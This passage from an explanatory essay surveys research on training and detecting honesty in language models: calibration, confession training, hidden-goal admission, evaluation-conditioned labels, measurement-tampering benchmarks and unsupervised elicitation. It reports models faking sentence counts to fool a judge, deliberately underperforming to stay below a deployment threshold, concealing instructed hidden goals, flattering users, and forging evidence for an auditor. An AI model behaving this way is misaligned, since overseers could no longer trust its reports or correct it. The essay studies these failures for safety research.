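| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
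| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers made its confidence less reliable on unfamiliar questions than before training. The calibration reward more than halved the error in its confidence on these questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the remaining error was seven times as large as on familiar questions, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

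Little of the improvement depended on knowledge that only the model had. A separate classifier, trained to judge whether another model's answers were right, had an error of 0.24 on unfamiliar questions, close to the 0.21 in the table. The experiment shows that calibration partly carries over between subjects. It hardly tests Christiano's worry, because the unfamiliar questions were as checkable as the familiar ones and the model gained nothing by overstating its confidence on them.

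### Confessions

A calibration reward requires someone to know the right answer, but OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that does not. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model can earn both rewards by cheating and then admitting it.

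In one example, a user asked for a letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that it might not get the counts exactly right. It then added "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which made the letter look correct. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they think a model usually won't try to cheat in its confession too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In its confession, a denial might still fool the judge half the time. But if the model shows exactly how it cheated, the judge only has to verify that account. As long as the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the truth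 has a higher expected reward than denying it.

OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. During training, the model learned to give answers that fooled the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until they reported nearly 100% of its failures.

This is good evidence that a weak judge can train honesty about faults it would have missed. But the judge must be able to confirm a fault once the model points it out, which is easy with a miscounted sentence. If someone stole the SmartVault's diamond using undiscovered physics, the judge couldn't confirm a truthful confession and might score it lower than a denial.

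Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed must be higher, and would be 8.8% if, for example, it broke its instructions half the time. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Confessions would therefore do little about robot agents that declare success without looking again.

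Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Confessions became more complete on most tests but appeared to get worse on one. In that test, the model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. Most of the new failures to confess fully were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

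A judge can check a wrong answer much more easily than a motive, so a model that is honest only where someone can check would probably show this pattern. The pattern is weak evidence of such a model, though, because the model may not have represented its motive clearly enough to report it. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might confess honestly to everything people ask about and still not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

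### From factual errors to hidden goals

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested carry-over more directly. They trained GPT-4.1 on two versions of each of 385 school-level questions. In one version the model answers correctly and confirms the answer when asked, and in the other it answers wrongly and then admits the error.

They then gave the model tasks with a second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost much more, and instructed it to keep that goal confidential. The model always denied having such a goal before training but nearly always admitted it afterwards. When it had no hidden goal, it falsely confessed to one in at most 1% of cases. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals detected with the share of admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending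 on the task.

None of the training examples involved secrets, goals or tools, so honesty carried over to situations very different from those in training. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to answering the objection, because the model knew the answer, had instructions to hide it and had never received feedback on that kind of question.

In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues selected very hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. When the training labels matched the facts, the model learned to reject an answer it believed and confirm one it didn't, and most of the carry-over disappeared. When the labels matched the model's beliefs instead, much of the carry-over returned.

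Training a model on checkable facts rewards honesty only when the model already believes the correct label. Otherwise, it rewards the model for saying something it doesn't believe. If 70% of a model's beliefs are true, correct labels contradict the other 30%. Raising the share of true beliefs to 95% leaves only 5% contradicted. Grounding can therefore help honesty indirectly, by making more of the model's beliefs agree with the labels.

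The main result has two limits. First, the hidden goals came from written instructions, and a model may be unable to describe a goal it acquired during training. Second, admitting the goal meant disobeying an order to conceal it, and the trained model had become less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that disobedience was the main cause of the model's apparent honesty, but it may explain some of it.

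### Asking for an ideal judge

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* uses labels to tell a model what kind of judge it faces. After training, the model receives a label describing a better judge than any it has encountered.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each text labelled by viewpoint. They then gave the model a new label, "UNBIASED", and asked it to respond to pairs of prompts from opposing sides. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same texts without labels. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit. But the original model scored 82.0% when given the same request to be unbiased, although it refused to answer more often. The labels reduced the damage from biased training but didn't make the model fairer than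 it was before that training.

The other experiment comes closer to honesty. A 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. The label gave the judge's "suggestibility" as a percentage. If the user's sum was wrong, the rewards were

- 1 for telling the user so;
- s for agreeing, where s = 1.5 × suggestibility.

During training, the labels ranged from 33% to 100%. With the label set to 0% suggestibility, the trained model agreed with 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Six of the resulting models learned to use the label, while three stayed sycophantic, meaning they kept agreeing with users who were wrong.

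Even the successful runs required little extrapolation. Telling the truth already earned more than agreeing with a wrong sum at every suggestibility label below 67%, which covers half the training range. At 40%, for example, agreeing earned only 0.6. At 0%, the model therefore only had to keep doing what training had rewarded at 40%. Everyone involved could also check the sums, so the experiment gives little evidence about uncheckable questions.

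The researchers acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that a model might use the label only to work out which real judge is scoring it. It would then have no reason to answer as if an imaginary ideal judge were scoring it, and the method would fail where developers most need it.

### Detecting tampered measurements

These methods change what a model says. Researchers can also train a model on trustworthy measurements, then try to read the truth from it when someone may have tampered with new measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a small version of the SmartVault. The vault is a list in a computer program, and one object in the list is called Diamond. Lines of code representing a protector and a robber change the list. Three measurements then check its contents for shine, hardness and the printed word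 "Diamond".

In a genuine success, all three measurements are positive because the diamond is still there. In a fake one, they are positive even though the robber has taken the diamond, because an equally hard rock is in its place and altered code produces the right shine and the right word.

The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of the truth. They had two sets of examples:

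- a trusted set, with simple actions and measurements that were always right;
- an untrusted set, in which some successes were fake and nothing told the detector which.

They made three more datasets with the same structure. Four techniques beat the simplest methods on the diamond dataset, but results on the others were less encouraging. One dataset consisted of stories about an AI that was told to make a profit but sometimes forged evidence for an auditor instead. Probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than chance, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. Another dataset consisted of computer programs that all passed their tests, though some were wrong. The new techniques did worse than the simple ones on this dataset.

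The technique that worked best on most of the datasets looked for signs of failed tampering. If someone hacks one camera but not another, the two recordings disagree. A probe can learn what such cases have in common and may then recognise tampering that fooled every sensor. But *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's commentary, notes that some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. On most datasets, the technique also performed far worse than a detector trained on the true answers.

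Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a similar test later in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using a version of Mallen and colleagues' models that make errors for "Bob" but not for "Alice". They suspected that earlier detectors had partly learned to recognise the name Alice, so they gave each role 16 names and trained and tested the detectors on different names. Detection became harder on most tasks, which suggests the original result was too optimistic.

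Johnston and colleagues trained their detectors on correct answers to the easiest quarter of questions and tested them on the hardest quarter. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another. On the second model, every average for tasks other than arithmetic was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

### From easy questions to hard ones

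People can check easy questions more often than hard ones, so it matters whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated the difficulty of questions in six datasets using the results of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

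which estimates an ability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, β, for each question. They then divided each dataset into ten levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others.

Training helped most on neighbouring difficulty levels, and the benefit shrank as the gap widened. On distant levels, some models scored lower than they had before training. Human ratings of the questions' difficulty had little relation to how difficult they were for models, so questions that people can easily check may not be easy for a model.

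Other results are more encouraging. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes models that learned mathematics with feedback from a teacher model. Those trained on grade-school problems had final scores within two points of those trained on very advanced ones. But the teacher gave feedback at every level, and overseers would have no such teacher for questions beyond their own ability.

Both studies measure ability. A model may fail a hard question because it can't solve it, so the failure doesn't show whether it would honestly report a solution it had found. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the issue by testing ways to get true answers from a model on questions nobody has labelled. One method trains a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applies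 it to harder material.

Canavan and colleagues added distractions to mathematical word problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. On questions about the accuracy of political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than the truth. Farquhar and colleagues had raised this objection to probes trained without labels, and these results extend it to other methods.

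They also mixed mathematical solutions with statements of political values, which have no agreed answer. A good method would assign high confidence to its judgments of the mathematics and low confidence to those of the values, but every method assigned about the same confidence to both. In one notable success, the probe trained on number comparisons distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 in a 70-billion-parameter model, though only 0.67 in an 8-billion-parameter one.

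*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar boundary inside Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement worked well on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic lies did not work on these five kinds. The gap was wider in models that had been through post-training, so ordinary assistant training may make this carry-over harder. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on every one, so the model contains a general signal of truth that training on a single kind can miss. Developers who reward honesty only on factual questions may therefore fail to reduce a model's flattery.

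### Unchecked and uncheckable

Some questions go unchecked only because checking them all would take too much work. Checking a few of these at random is better than hoping that honesty carries over from other questions. If a model can't predict which answers trainers will check, it can't limit its honesty to those. Suppose a false report of success gains a model 1 point if nobody checks it, and trainers thoroughly investigate 5% of reports and deduct 30 points for each false one. Lying then earns an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55 points.

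This depends on the model not recognising when someone is checking, and recent models have become better at recognising tests. It also doesn't help with questions that nobody can answer, however much effort they put in. In every experiment described here, the researchers knew the right answer or had another way to judge the result, so they could tell when a method had failed. Canavan and colleagues point out that overseers who rely on such methods for questions beyond human ability couldn't tell, and might learn of a failure only when it caused a disaster.
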